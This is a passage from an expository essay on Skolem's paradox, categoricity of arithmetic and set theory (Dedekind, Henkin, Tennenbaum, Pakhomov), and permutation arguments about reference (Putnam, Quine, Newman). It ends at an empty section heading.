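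Skolem's contemporaries were slow to agree on what he had shown. Fraenkel suspected a mistake in the proof and still treated the paradox as unsolved in 1928. Von Neumann understood it by 1925 and saw in it "one more reason here to entertain reservations about set theory".

### Is "uncountable" relative?

The philosophical argument that grew out of the address has two premises:

1. If the axioms of set theory have a model, they have a countable one.
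2. Nothing except the axioms fixes what "set" and "member" mean.

It concludes that "uncountable" has no absolute meaning, only a meaning relative to a model.

The first premise is a theorem, so the dispute is about the second. The logician John Myhill argued in 1951 that "∈" already means "is a member of", and that the relations in countable models are not membership. The philosopher W. D. Hart pointed out in 1970 that physicists are confident that there are forces, although no part of physics picks out its subject matter uniquely. On this view, people understood "all sets" before anyone wrote axioms, and the axioms describe what they understood.

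The way set theorists work gives this view some support. Nobody asks whether the axioms of group theory are correct, but Bays notes that set theorists ask this about the axioms of ZFC, and also ask whether to add new ones, as though they had a notion of set to check them against.

Skolem answered that the older notion of set had led to contradictions. Janè thinks this was unfair to Cantor, because the contradictions come from the principle that every condition determines a set, which Cantor never held. But Janè also thinks Skolem needed only the weaker claim that nobody has shown without the axioms that there are uncountable sets. Cantor's argument for an uncountable set depends on there being a set of all sets of whole numbers. Someone could instead hold that we can always define more sets of whole numbers but that they never form a complete totality.

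The modern picture of the universe of sets does not settle this, because it presupposes the disputed notion of "all the subsets". In that picture, sets form in stages, and each stage contains all the subsets of the one before.

This reply shows that Myhill and Hart assume an uncountable totality without proving that there is one. It does not show that their assumption is false or meaningless, and the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem gives them no reason to abandon it, since they can explain every countable model as one that leaves sets out. The theorem therefore cannot establish relativity on its own. The case for relativity depends on the doubts about "all the subsets", which one could have without knowing of any countable model. If those doubts are justified, the theorem shows precisely which notions are at risk, such as "uncountable" but not "has seventeen members".

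Those who accept the second premise must also decide whether it applies to arithmetic. A set is countable if the whole numbers are enough to number its members. If only first-order axioms fixed the meaning of "whole number", "countable" would be relative too, because arithmetic has non-standard models. In 1922 Skolem could avoid this problem because he took arithmetic for granted, and his proof needs little else. If ZFC is consistent, it has a model whose objects are whole numbers and whose ∈ is a relation definable in arithmetic. By 1958, according to Janè, Skolem regarded all mathematical notions as relative, which makes it hard to say in what sense his models are countable.

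Some philosophers go beyond relativity and claim that every set is really countable. Tarski objected in 1958 that the upward theorem supports the opposite claim equally well. Benacerraf later described a model in which ω itself has uncountably many members, so one could equally call "countably infinite" the relative notion. Skolem's defence was that the upward theorem presupposes the uncountable sets whose existence he questioned. We have rules for generating the whole numbers, but nobody has given comparable rules for generating an uncountable set. That is a good reason not to assume that uncountable sets exist, but it does not show that the power set of ω is countable.

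Moore (1985), in *Set Theory, Skolem's Paradox and the Tractatus*, argued that relativism is difficult even to state. The relativist wants to say that the power set of ω is uncountable from our point of view but may be countable from another. According to Moore, we can make sense of this claim only within some framework, and within that framework it is mistaken. The earlier example supports him, because P is countable but lacks D, so it is not what we mean by "the power set of ω".

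### Many universes of sets

The set theorist Joel Hamkins accepts something close to the relativist's conclusion, but for a different reason. Set theorists now spend much of their time building and comparing models, and Hamkins argues that none of these models is the real universe of sets. He calls the whole range of models the multiverse.

His main example is forcing, the method Cohen invented to enlarge models. Let a be an infinite set that is uncountable in our countable model M. We start with a finite list of members of a and consider the requirements, definable in M, that any finite list can be extended to meet. One is that a particular member of a appears in the list. There are only countably many such requirements, so from outside M we can number them and extend our list to meet them one at a time. This produces an infinite list of all the members of a. Adding the list to M, along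 with everything that can be constructed from it and M's objects, gives a larger model of ZFC in which a is countable.

This gives a clear sense to the claim that every set is countable from some point of view. It also explains a preference for the countable that Tarski's objection had made look arbitrary, because an uncountable set can always become countable in a further extension and then stays countable in every extension after that. If a is P, however, the larger model also contains the set of all n that do not belong to the nth set on the new list. That set is not in P, so P is no longer the power set of ω there. The larger model's own power set of ω is uncountable in that model, because no model of ZFC contains a list of its own power set of ω. Moore's point therefore holds in the multiverse too.

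The construction worked because M was countable, so we could number the requirements. Someone who believes in a single universe of all sets can accept every step and still deny that the construction applies to that universe, which already contains every list there is. Hamkins thinks every universe has such extensions, because set theorists find it natural to reason as if these extensions exist.

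## Stronger logic and computability as ways to a unique model

First-order arithmetic has an induction axiom for every formula, and non-standard numbers survive because no formula defines the set of ordinary ones. The obvious remedy is an induction axiom about sets. In second-order logic, "all" and "some" can range over sets of objects as well as over objects, so one axiom can do the work of infinitely many:

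∀X ((X0 ∧ ∀x (Xx → XSx)) → ∀x Xx)

"Xx" means "x belongs to X". This axiom is the everyday form of induction, and together with P1 and P2 it makes up second-order arithmetic. Väänänen notes that addition and multiplication need no axioms of their own, because second-order logic can define both from 0 and S.

Non-standard numbers now disappear, because the axiom applies to the set of a model's ordinary numbers, which must therefore be the whole domain.

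### Dedekind's theorem

The mathematician Richard Dedekind published essentially these axioms in 1888. As Maddy and Väänänen explain in *Philosophical Uses of Categoricity Arguments* (2023), he wanted to characterise the numbers by logic alone, without relying on intuitions of space or time. The main difficulty, he wrote in a letter to a critic, is that a collection with a starting object and a successor function may contain "alien intruders" besides the objects we want. Keeping only the objects we can reach from the start in finitely many steps would exclude them, but "finitely many" already presupposes the numbers. Dedekind instead kept only the objects that belong to every set that contains the starting object and the successor of each of its members. The induction axiom is another way of putting this.

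Dedekind then proved that any two models of the axioms are isomorphic. Let model M have starting object 0 and successor function S, and let model N have 0′ and S′. We need a pairing that matches 0 with 0′ and successors with successors. Dedekind built this pairing from pairings of longer and longer initial stretches, but there is a shorter way.

Call a set of pairs closed if it contains (0, 0′) and, whenever it contains (x, y), also contains (Sx, S′y). Let F be the set of pairs that belong to every closed set. F is itself closed, so it is the smallest closed set.

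By induction in M, every object in M has a partner in N, since 0 has 0′, and if x has y, then Sx has S′y. No object in M has more than one. Suppose F contained a pair (0, b) with b different from 0′. We could remove this pair and still have a closed set, because 0 is not a successor, so no other pair requires (0, b). But F is the smallest closed set, so it contains no such pair. Now suppose x has exactly one partner, y, and F contains a pair (Sx, b) with b different from S′y. Only a pair (x, a) with S′a = b would require it, and F contains no such pair because x's only partner is y, so again we could remove it. By induction, every object in M has exactly one partner. The same argument with M and N exchanged shows that every object in N has exactly one partner in M, so F is an isomorphism.

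The proof fails for first-order arithmetic at one step. If M is the whole numbers and N is a non-standard model, F still exists, but it leaves the non-standard numbers in N without partners. First-order induction doesn't rule this out because it applies only to sets that a formula defines, and no formula defines the set of ordinary numbers in N, which are the ones with partners.

The same method applies to other structures. If the axiom about least upper bounds covers all sets of numbers, every model of the axioms for the reals is isomorphic to the real numbers, so no model can lack π. In set theory, a single second-order axiom replaces all the separation axioms. The countable model M built from Skolem's theorem violates this axiom, because M contains every member of the set D but not D itself. Zermelo proved in 1930 that, given any two models of second-order ZFC, either they are isomorphic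 or one is isomorphic to an initial part of the other.

Because of its extra strength, second-order logic is neither compact nor complete. Suppose we add the name c and the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on to second-order arithmetic. Every finite part of the resulting list has a model, but the whole list has none, so compactness fails. Completeness fails too, because it implies compactness. This means no sound system of rules with finite proofs can derive everything that follows from second-order axioms.

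### Henkin's models

In 1950 Leon Henkin gave another way to read the same formulas. A Henkin model has a domain and a collection G of sets and relations on that domain, and the variable X ranges over the sets in G. G need not contain every subset of the domain, but it must satisfy the comprehension axioms, so every formula, including formulas about the sets in G, determines a set or relation in G. If G contains every subset and every relation on the domain, the model is full.

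Henkin proved that the usual rules of second-order logic derive exactly the sentences that are true in all Henkin models. Under this reading completeness and compactness hold again, so non-standard numbers return. The axioms about c now have a model, and in it every set in G that contains 0 and the successor of each of its members contains every number in the model. The set of ordinary numbers meets this condition but does not contain every number in the model, so it is not in G. Skolem's paradox arises in a similar way, because the list that would show a set to be countable is missing from the model.

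Dedekind's theorem applies only to full models, in which X ranges over all subsets of the domain. Anyone who uses it to explain how people single out the whole numbers must first explain how they single out the full reading, and Putnam remarked in 1980 that using the formulas does not do so. Defining "full" within set theory does not help if first-order axioms are all that fix the meaning of "set". By compactness, ZFC (if consistent) has models in which ω has non-standard members. In such a model, it is still true that all full models of second-order arithmetic are isomorphic to ω, even though its ω is non-standard when viewed from outside.

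Button and Walsh discuss several weaker additions to first-order logic that run into the same trouble. One is a quantifier for "there are finitely many", with an axiom that every number has finitely many numbers below it. Another is a quantifier for "there are exactly as many … as …", with an axiom that x = y if there are as many numbers below x as below y. A non-standard number w breaks this rule, because infinitely many numbers lie below it, so there are as many below w as below Sw. A third option is to allow infinitely long sentences and add "everything is 0, or S0, or SS0, or …". All of these make arithmetic categorical, but each depends on a notion that was in question, namely "finite", "equally many", or whatever the dots stand for.

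The circle matters less to someone who never doubted the notion of "all subsets". The philosopher Stewart Shapiro starts from the premise that mathematicians plainly talk about one structure of whole numbers. First-order logic cannot account for this, so he concludes that they must understand something stronger. The inference is reasonable, but it does not explain how they came to that understanding.

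Timothy Bays has pointed out that those who press the circularity objection also face a difficulty. First-order formulas can have any finite length but not an infinite one, and truth is defined for them step by step, following their construction. If "finite" is indefinite, so are "formula" and "proof", and so are the theorems used to produce the non-standard models. A sceptic therefore cannot be sure of the compactness theorem while doubting whether anyone means the ordinary numbers. Her doubt may still be sound, but she must either find another basis for it or present her argument as a refutation of her opponent's own assumptions.

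### Logical pinpointing

In his 2012 essay *Logical Pinpointing*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, asks what makes "2 + 2 = 4" true. He proposes that the axioms of arithmetic pick out a subject matter, and that "2 + 2 = 4" is about whatever they pick out. He doubts that its truth is only a matter of following from the Peano axioms, since thinking about numbers does not feel like making up assumptions and deducing their consequences. His proposal requires axioms with only one model, so in the sequel, *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers*, he argues that defining the numbers requires second-order logic.

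Yudkowsky wanted to get meaning from inference, but the economist Steven Landsburg replied in *Accounting for Numbers* that inference in second-order logic already depends on meaning. Nobody can work out all the consequences of second-order axioms from the forms of sentences without knowing what the sentences mean, and in particular what "all sets" covers. Landsburg concluded that Yudkowsky had accounted for numbers only by reducing the problem to accounting for sets.

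Readers of the essay objected, as Myhill and Hart did about sets, that people knew which structure they wanted to talk about long before anyone had categorical axioms for it. One commenter guessed Yudkowsky would reply that we cannot explain the numbers to an artificial intelligence by calling them the things one counts with. But an AI that knows nothing of numbers or sets would receive the second-order axioms as strings of symbols with rules for deriving others. Non-standard Henkin models satisfy everything those rules derive, so the second-order axioms would not single out the standard numbers for the AI any more than the first-order axioms did. Axioms are still useful for teaching, as the guessed reply suggests, because a listener who already understands "all sets" can learn from them exactly which structure the speaker has in mind.

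Another commenter defended second-order arithmetic more modestly, as a universal way of picking out the numbers in any situation. A precise result supports this view.

### Uniqueness without models

Dedekind's proof uses only sets that formulas define, both in forming the set F and in applying induction. The comprehension axioms guarantee that these sets exist, so one can write out the whole proof using the rules of second-order logic, without assuming that X ranges over every subset.

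Let PA(N, 0, S) abbreviate a single formula: 0 is in N, S takes members of N to members of N, 0 is not the successor of anything in N, different members have different successors, and every set of members of N that contains 0 and the successor of each of its members contains all of N. The theorem that the rules derive is then:

For all N₁, 0₁, S₁, N₂, 0₂ and S₂, if PA(N₁, 0₁, S₁) and PA(N₂, 0₂, S₂), there is an isomorphism between them.

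This sentence is about objects and sets of objects, not about sentences, interpretations or truth. Philosophers call such a result internal categoricity, and the American philosopher Charles Parsons seems to have been the first to use one, in 1990.

The rules derive the theorem, so it is true in every Henkin model. To see why, suppose G contained a copy of the ordinary numbers and also a longer, non-standard line, and both satisfied PA. By comprehension, G would contain the F that connects them, and therefore the set of the longer line's members that have partners. But that set contains the starting object and the successor of each of its members without being the entire line, so the longer line would not satisfy PA. Each Henkin model therefore has only one structure of numbers, up to isomorphism. As Väänänen points out, different Henkin models can still have different structures, and some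 of these are non-standard.

Väänänen also proved a version for first-order logic. It concerns two copies of Peano arithmetic about the same objects, one with + and × and the other with +′ and ×′. If the induction axioms of each copy cover formulas that contain the symbols of both, the two arithmetics are isomorphic. A number can encode a finite list of pairs, so a formula can express "some number encodes a list that starts with (0, 0′), moves from each pair to the pair of their successors, and ends with (x, y)". Induction in the first arithmetic shows that every x has such a y, and induction in the second shows that every y has such an x.

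This is consistent with the existence of non-standard models. We can relabel the objects of a countable non-standard model with the whole numbers, and let +′ and ×′ be its operations. All the induction axioms are true when their formulas contain only the model's own symbols. Once formulas may also contain the ordinary + and ×, one of them defines the objects that come a finite number of steps after 0′, and induction fails for that formula.

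### Kurt, Michael and intolerance

Parsons imagines two people, Kurt and Michael, who each do arithmetic with their own words for "number", "zero" and "successor". They learn each other's words, and Kurt wonders whether Michael's numbers have the same structure as his. Parsons treats induction as an open-ended rule that applies to any predicate a person comes to understand, including those learned from others. If both men use it this way, Kurt can define a function that takes his zero to Michael's zero and his successors to Michael's successors, and prove that it is an isomorphism. So if they disagree about a sentence of arithmetic, only one can be right.

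Parsons wanted to do this without second-order logic, because he holds that the idea of number is more elementary than that of set. Maddy and Väänänen found that first-order axioms are not enough if Kurt and Michael's vocabulary contains only zero and successor. Suppose Kurt's numbers form an ordinary line, and Michael's form a separate ordinary line plus a two-way chain. Every first-order induction axiom in their joint vocabulary is true, because no first-order sentence in that vocabulary distinguishes this situation from one with two ordinary lines. The known first-order theorems that do produce an isomorphism assume either that a further arithmetic covers both men's numbers or that Kurt and Michael are already talking about the same objects. Maddy and Väänänen doubt that Kurt is entitled to either assumption.

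The argument also assumes that Michael accepts induction for Kurt's words. If Michael's numbers were non-standard and Kurt's ordinary, "has a partner among Kurt's numbers" would be true of Michael's zero, and of the successor of any number it was true of, but not of all his numbers. Michael would be wrong to apply induction to it, although nothing in his own arithmetic would show this. Kurt can take Michael at his word, as people normally do, but a sceptic will not.

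Button and Walsh derive a further consequence in a book of 2018, and they call it intolerance. For every sentence φ of second-order arithmetic, the rules of second-order logic derive:

Either φ is true of every N, 0 and S that satisfy PA, or not-φ is true of every N, 0 and S that satisfy PA.

φ cannot hold in one such structure and fail in another, because the two are isomorphic. The axioms of group theory, by contrast, leave open whether x × y always equals y × x, since it does in some groups and not in others. Someone who thinks that arithmetic is like group theory, with many equally good structures that disagree about some sentences, therefore contradicts a theorem if she states her view in second-order logic.

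Intolerance does not settle which half of the disjunction is true. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the rules prove neither that the axioms of second-order arithmetic are consistent nor that they are inconsistent. The consistency sentence is true in some Henkin models and false in others, although within each model it has the same truth value in all structures of numbers. Maddy and Väänänen raise the same point about set theory, where a version of intolerance applies to the continuum hypothesis, the claim that every infinite set of real numbers can be paired one to one with either the whole numbers or all the real numbers. Button and Walsh think this makes it hard to argue that the hypothesis has no definite truth value. But its truth value can still vary between Henkin models, so the doubt about whether it has a definite one seems to remain.

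Button and Walsh concede in the 2018 book that no internal result can show that a theory pins down one structure in the model-theorist's sense, even up to isomorphism. The reason, given in their earlier paper, is that a sentence that mentions no language cannot imply anything about how language connects with its objects. To draw such a conclusion we would have to add principles about truth and interpretation, and the question whether "all sets" has its full meaning would then return. Kurt and Michael do gain some assurance that they share one arithmetic. Parsons answers the sceptic differently, saying that each of us can only use our own language to say what its words refer to, so "27" refers to 27.

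### Tennenbaum's theorem

Another way to exclude the non-standard models is to keep the first-order axioms and require that people be able to calculate in the model. A model is computable if its objects are whole numbers, or strings of symbols that a program can number, and programs can carry out its operations on them. The ordinary numbers in decimal notation are one example. The American mathematician Stanley Tennenbaum proved in 1959 that no countable non-standard model of Peano arithmetic is computable. Neither addition nor multiplication is computable in such a model.

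In *An Analysis of Tennenbaum's Theorem in Constructive Type Theory*, Hermes and Kirst (2024) compare several proofs of the theorem and check most of the details by computer. The following sketch is close to a version they credit to Makholm.

No program can separate the following two sets of programs. Number all programs, and let A contain those that halt with output 0 when given their own number, and B those that halt with output 1. Suppose some set included all of A and none of B, and a program gave 1 for the numbers of programs in that set and 0 for all other numbers. If this program outputs 1 when given its own number, it is in B, so it is not in the set and should have output 0. If it outputs 0, it is in A, so it is in the set and should have output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so no such program exists.

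We also need a way to encode sets as numbers. Let p₀, p₁, p₂, … be the primes 2, 3, 5, …. The number 14 = 2 × 7 encodes the set {0, 3}, because its prime divisors are p₀ and p₃. The axioms of Peano arithmetic imply that for every formula and every bound w, some number c encodes the set of numbers below w that satisfy the formula.

Take a non-standard number w in a non-standard model, and let the formula be "program u halts on its own number with output 0 in fewer than w steps". The model contains a number c that encodes the u below w for which this is true. Let D be the set of ordinary numbers u such that p_u divides c in the model. We can show that D includes all of A and none of B:

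- If u is in A, the run of program u has some ordinary number of steps, which is less than w. The model agrees with the whole numbers about every particular finished calculation, so u is in D.
- If u is in B, the model agrees that program u halts with output 1. The axioms imply that a program has at most one output, so u is not in D.

Therefore no program can decide which numbers are in D, but a program that could add in the model would be able to. To decide whether 3 divides c, for example, it could go through the objects of the model until it found a q such that c is q + q + q, or q + q + q + 1, or q + q + q + 2. The axioms imply that there is exactly one such q and that only one of the three cases holds, so the search would end. The same method works for every ordinary prime. So no program can add in the model.

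If a program could multiply, it could instead look for a q such that 2^c equals q × q × q, twice that, or four times that. So no program can multiply in the model either.

Even the part about addition depends on the axioms for multiplication. Consider pairs (q, n), where q is a non-negative fraction and n is an integer that is not negative if q is 0. We add them part by part, so (1/2, 3) + (1/3, −5) = (5/6, −2). The pairs (0, n) are the ordinary numbers, and all others are non-standard. Every first-order sentence about addition alone that is true of the whole numbers is also true of these pairs, and anyone can add them with pencil and paper. With successor alone, there is an even simpler example, an ordinary line followed by a two-way chain, in which a program can easily find the next object.

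Hermes and Kirst also discuss a variant by the philosopher David McCarty. Some systems of constructive mathematics are consistent with the assumption that every function from numbers to numbers is computable. With that and a few other assumptions, first-order arithmetic with constructive logic has no non-standard models, so it is categorical.

### Does calculating fix which numbers we mean?

Volker Halbach and Leon Horsten used Tennenbaum's theorem in 2005 to explain how people can talk about the ordinary numbers. People use "+" and "×" for operations that they can carry out on numerals, so an interpretation on which nobody could carry them out is not what they mean. By Tennenbaum's theorem, every remaining interpretation that satisfies Peano arithmetic is isomorphic to the whole numbers. The proposal is attractive because it appeals to something children learn at school and requires no grasp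 of "all sets of numbers".

Tim Button and Peter Smith objected in 2012 that the theorem does not help with any problem there may be about how we grasp the ordinary numbers. A function is computable if some program halts with the right output after finitely many steps, so anyone who wonders what fixes the meaning of "finite" will wonder the same about "computable". For example, the axioms imply that the school method of adding in columns comes to an end for any two numbers. In a non-standard model this is true of the non-standard numbers too, because the model contains "calculations" with a non-standard number of steps. The sentence "addition is computable", formulated in arithmetic, is therefore true in these models, so adding it as an axiom would not exclude them.

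A defender of the argument can answer that it depends on people's actual ability to add, whatever they say about it, and never depended on an extra axiom. This seems right as far as it goes, since an ability is different from a description of it. But people have only ever added finitely many pairs of numbers, none with more digits than they had time to write, while the theorem requires an operation that is computable for every pair in the domain. To get from what people do to that operation, we have to include what they could do given any finite amount of time and paper. "Finite" must have its ordinary meaning here, and the argument contains no explanation of how the word got that meaning.

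A result by Fedor Pakhomov shows that the argument also depends on the choice of basic vocabulary. Two theories are definitionally equivalent if each can define the other's symbols so that they become one theory in two vocabularies. Every model of one can then be redescribed as a model of the other. Peano arithmetic, for instance, is definitionally equivalent to a theory of finite sets. To get from numbers to sets, we write m in binary and count n as a member of m if the digit that stands for 2ⁿ is 1. The number 5, which is 101 in binary, becomes the set {0, 2}.

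Pakhomov (2022), in *How to Escape Tennenbaum's Theorem*, constructed a theory that is definitionally equivalent to Peano arithmetic and has a computable non-standard model. Its only non-logical symbol is a three-place predicate, K. He defined K so that x is a member of y exactly when Kxyz is true for every z. A program that decides K can show that x is not a member of y by finding a z for which Kxyz is false, but it cannot show in this way that x is a member of y, because there are always more objects to try.

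This leaves room to build a model in stages. A program guesses which sentences will be true in the model and fixes a few more facts about K at each stage. Some guesses turn out to be wrong, but the theory guarantees that some objects fit any finite pattern of facts about K, so the program can reassign the objects it has already introduced without changing any of those facts. To make sure that the model is non-standard, Pakhomov first adds a false sentence that Peano arithmetic cannot refute, such as "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". Tennenbaum's theorem still applies, so no program can compute addition in this model, although one can decide K.

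The same construction works for set theory. If its axioms are consistent, some theory definitionally equivalent to them has a computable model. So a program can decide the one basic relation of a model in which it is true that there are uncountable sets.

Pakhomov also proved that no theory definitionally equivalent to T, the set of all first-order truths of arithmetic, has a computable non-standard model. Nobody can use this limit by writing down axioms, though, because no program can list axioms from which exactly the sentences in T follow.

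If people learned arithmetic in terms of K and could decide K for any three objects, they could compute everything their basic vocabulary stands for and might still mean non-standard numbers. Halbach and Horsten can reply that we are not such people, because we add and multiply. This is fair, but it makes the argument depend on which operations we happen to perform, so computability alone no longer picks out the ordinary numbers.

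### A machine that calculates

Suppose a machine has the axioms of Peano arithmetic and can add and multiply numerals of any length, given enough storage. The numerals with these operations are isomorphic to the whole numbers. By Tennenbaum's theorem, no change of notation or program could make such a machine calculate in a non-standard model. If the machine's "+" stands for the addition it performs, and its variables range over the objects it can add, then its axioms are about the whole numbers, up to isomorphism.

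The condition on the variables is hard to justify from the machine's behaviour. Every non-standard model contains the ordinary numbers, with their usual sums and products, so it agrees with everything the machine will ever print. The output therefore does not show whether "for all x" also covers numbers that the machine will never receive as input. Someone who can already pick out the ordinary numbers can stipulate that it does not, but the machine cannot do so by adding the sentence "all numbers are ones I can calculate with", because that sentence also has non-standard readings.

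Real machines also run out of storage. An eight-digit calculator stops at 99,999,999, so its behavior fits many structures that match the whole numbers up to that limit and differ beyond it.

People have similar limits, and some infer from them that a numerical pattern can fail for large numbers. Maddy and Väänänen describe experiments by Josephine Relaford-Doyle and Rafael Núñez, who showed college students a picture proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n². Each odd number adds a border of dots to a square, making the next larger square. The researchers then asked students who understood this and expected it to hold for 7 or 8 whether it might fail for some large number. Only a third of those trained in mathematical proof and fewer than a tenth of the others rejected the idea outright. Nearly 40% of the untrained students found an exception plausible. One student majoring in mathematics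 and computer science explained that for large numbers "there's not enough space and it doesn't work anymore".

Maddy and Väänänen call these findings preliminary, but think they may show that the everyday picture of 1, 2, 3 and so on can be understood in more than one way. A machine with the induction axioms would give the same answer as the students who rejected any exception, since the axioms imply that there is none. Its answer would be the same whether its variables ranged over the ordinary numbers or a non-standard model.

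## Same truths about different objects: permutations and Newman's objection

Suppose people do grasp "all sets of numbers", so that the second-order axioms of arithmetic have only one model up to isomorphism. Like any categorical theory, arithmetic would still leave open which objects it is about. For any theory, we can shuffle the objects of a model and change what the symbols refer to accordingly, and the same sentences stay true.

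### Shuffling the domain

Take any interpretation with domain D. A permutation of D is a function π that pairs the objects of D one to one with the objects of D, with none left over. We keep the domain and give every symbol a new value:

- If a name stood for a, it now stands for π(a).
- A predicate is now true of π(a) exactly when it was true of a.
- A relation symbol now holds from π(a) to π(b) exactly when it held from a to b.

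Function symbols and relation symbols with more places follow the same pattern. We can now prove that a formula is true of some objects under the old interpretation exactly when it is true of their images under the new one.

The claim holds for formulas like Rxy because of how we chose the new values. It holds for "x = y" because π never sends two objects to the same object. If it holds for two formulas, it also holds for anything built from them with "not" and "and". For formulas of the form "there is a y such that ψ", if b is a witness under the old interpretation, π(b) is a witness under the new one. Conversely, suppose c is a witness under the new interpretation. Every object in D is the image of some object, so c is π(b) for some b, and b is a witness under the old interpretation. This also covers "for all", as in the proof of the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem. A sentence has no free variables,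 so it has the same truth value under both interpretations.

The argument also works in second-order logic. A permutation maps each subset of D to the set of its members' images, and every subset of D is the image of exactly one subset, so the step for "there is a y" also works for "there is an X". Sher points out in *The model-theoretic argument* that the result holds in every logic with Tarski-style models.

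It also needs very little mathematics. Button, in *The Metamathematics of Putnam's Model-Theoretic Arguments*, carries out the proof in set theories with neither an axiom of infinity nor any form of choice, whereas the downward Löwenheim-Skolem theorem requires dependent choice. Even someone who doubts most of set theory therefore has to accept the result Button proves.

### A cat, a mat and a cherry

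Imagine a world with only three objects: a cat, a mat and a cherry. The cat is on the mat, and nothing else is on anything. The language has the words "cat", "mat" and "on". Three objects have six permutations, including the one that leaves everything in place, and they give the words these values:

| "cat" is true of | "mat" is true of | "on" holds only from |
|---|---|---|
| the cat | the mat | the cat to the mat |
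| the mat | the cat | the mat to the cat |
| the cherry | the mat | the cherry to the mat |
| the cat | the cherry | the cat to the cherry |
| the mat | the cherry | the mat to the cherry |
| the cherry | the cat | the cherry to the cat |

"A cat is on a mat" is true in every row. In the last row, "on" stands for a relation that has nothing to do with position, and the sentence is true because the cherry bears that relation to the cat. Other sentences keep their truth values too. "No mat is on a cat" is true in all six rows, and "everything is a cat or a mat" is false in all six.

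The trick depends on changing all the words together. If "cat" applied to the cherry while "mat" and "on" kept their ordinary meanings, the sentence would be false, since the cherry is not on the mat.

Permuting the objects leaves some values unchanged. All six readings contain three objects, and Sher notes that no permutation affects identity, "there is" or any statement of how many things there are. Predicates true of everything or of nothing are also unaffected. Button therefore requires at least two objects, and either a name or a relation that holds in some cases but not all. His condition is slightly too weak, because a two-place symbol that relates each thing only to itself meets it, yet no permutation changes that symbol's value.

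### Cats\* and mats\*

The six readings agree about the world as it is, but might disagree if things were different. The last row of the table lists the pair for which "on" holds. If the cat had wandered off the mat, "a cat is on a mat" would have been false in its ordinary sense, but the listed pair would still be the cherry and the cat. One might hope to exclude the strange readings by requiring them to preserve each sentence's truth value in every possible situation.

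Putnam, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), showed that this is not enough. He defined two new words, "cat\*" and "mat\*", whose application depends on the situation:

| Situation | Cats\* are | Mats\* are |
|---|---|---|
| Some cat is on some mat, and some cherry is on some tree | cherries | trees |
| Some cat is on some mat, and no cherry is on any tree | cats | mats |
| No cat is on any mat | cherries | quarks |

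"On" keeps its ordinary meaning. In the first situation, "a cat is on a mat" is true, and "a cat\* is on a mat\*" is also true because some cherry is on some tree. In the second, the two sentences mean the same thing and are both true. In the third, both are false, the starred one because cherries do not sit on quarks. So the two sentences have the same truth value in every possible situation. But the real world has both cats on mats and cherries on trees, so here "cat\*" refers to cherries.

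This works for only one sentence. If no cat were on a tree, "a cat is on a tree" would be false, but "a cat\* is on a tree" could still be true. To cover a whole language, Putnam returned to permutations, choosing one for each possible situation and letting all the words change reference, including "on". The proof above applies within each one, so every sentence has the same truth value under both readings in every situation. Putnam used this result in his argument that theory and evidence do not fix what words refer to.

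### Numbers as sets, and Quine's stand-ins

Benacerraf (1965), in *What Numbers Could Not Be*, imagines a simpler case in which two boys, Ernie and Johnny, learn set theory before arithmetic and are then told which sets the numbers are. Ernie learns von Neumann's version and Johnny learns Zermelo's. They agree about sums and about how many marbles are in a bag, but disagree about whether 3 belongs to 17, which is true only in Ernie's version. Nothing in the way people use number words favours either boy, so Benacerraf concludes that 3 is not a set. Avron and Grabmayr (2023), in *Breaking the Tie*, reply that mathematical practice gives good reasons to prefer von Neumann's version. The boys can disagree about whether 3 belongs to 17 because they both mean the same thing by "belongs to". If we permuted all sets and adjusted the meaning of every word to match, "belongs to" would change along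 with "3" and "17", and there would be no sentence to disagree about.

The American philosopher W. V. Quine applied the construction to language in general with what he called a proxy function, which gives every object a different stand-in. Each predicate is then true of the stand-ins for the things it used to be true of. The teaching handout *Ontological relativity II* (2019) gives the example of a function that takes each thing to the rest of the world. "Harry" then refers to everything except Harry, and "is tall" is true of anything that is the world minus a tall thing, so "Harry is tall" is still true.

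Quine thought no evidence could favour the ordinary reading, because people would accept the same sentences in the same circumstances on either reading. Reynolds (1994), in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, disagrees. Suppose the function takes London to Mount Everest, Everest to the moon and the moon to London. "London is foggy" then comes out roughly as "Everest is the stand-in for a foggy place". Someone who had good evidence that Everest never existed, but who could still see fog in London, would accept the first sentence and not the second. The two are therefore not equally good translations by Quine's own standard. This is a problem for Quine's argument from evidence, but not for the theorem, which concerns only truth values.

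### Newman's objection to Russell

A permutation starts from an interpretation under which a theory is true. The mathematician Max Newman considered a different case in a reply to Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), more than half a century before Putnam's book. In Newman's case, we know only a structure and not which relations have it.

Russell held that we know only the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions. For example, we may assume that the stimuli that make us hear different pitches form a series in some respect that corresponds to pitch, but we do not know what that respect is. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, Newman (1928) uses "same structure" to mean what logicians call isomorphism. He gives the example of a map of a group of people, with a dot for each person and a line between any two who are acquainted. If A knows B, B knows C,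 C knows D, D knows A and there are no other acquaintances, the map is a ring.

Newman took Russell's view to be that the external world has a certain structure with respect to some relation R, and that we know nothing else about R. He objected that any collection with the right number of members has that structure with respect to some relation. For example, if the structure is a ring of four, we can choose any four things, such as a cat, a mat, a cherry and a spoon, and let R hold between the cat and the mat, the mat and the cherry, the cherry and the spoon, and the spoon and the cat. Russell himself defined a relation as the class of pairs that satisfy some condition, so R is a relation. The claim that some relation arranges these things in a ring therefore amounts to the claim that there are four of them.

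Replacing a theory's symbols with variables shows exactly how much such claims convey. One first-order sentence can completely describe a structure with three objects and one relation. If we replace its relation symbol with a variable and put "there is a relation such that" in front, the result is true of every collection of three things and of no others. If we do the same with the second-order axioms of arithmetic, the result is true of exactly the countably infinite collections. First-order axioms for arithmetic convey even less. They have models of every infinite size, so the claim that some objects and relations satisfy them means only that there are infinitely many things.

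One could reply that the relation among the cat, mat, cherry and spoon is not real, since its only feature is that it holds between the pairs on a list. Newman called such relations "fictitious", but argued that real ones are just as easy to find. If we know at least one structure of the events, we can draw a map of it with a dot for each event, and name each event after its dot. Suppose the names are a, α, β and γ. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" links the event named a to each of the others and links no other pair. This relation is silly, but it is not fictitious in Newman's sense, and he thought a similar device would produce any other structure.

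Russell's defender would then have to claim that the structure belongs to an *important* relation. But if all we know about several relations is which pairs they link, we can't rank them by importance. Importance would have to be a basic, unexplained feature of the world, which Newman thought absurd.

### What naming the relation changes

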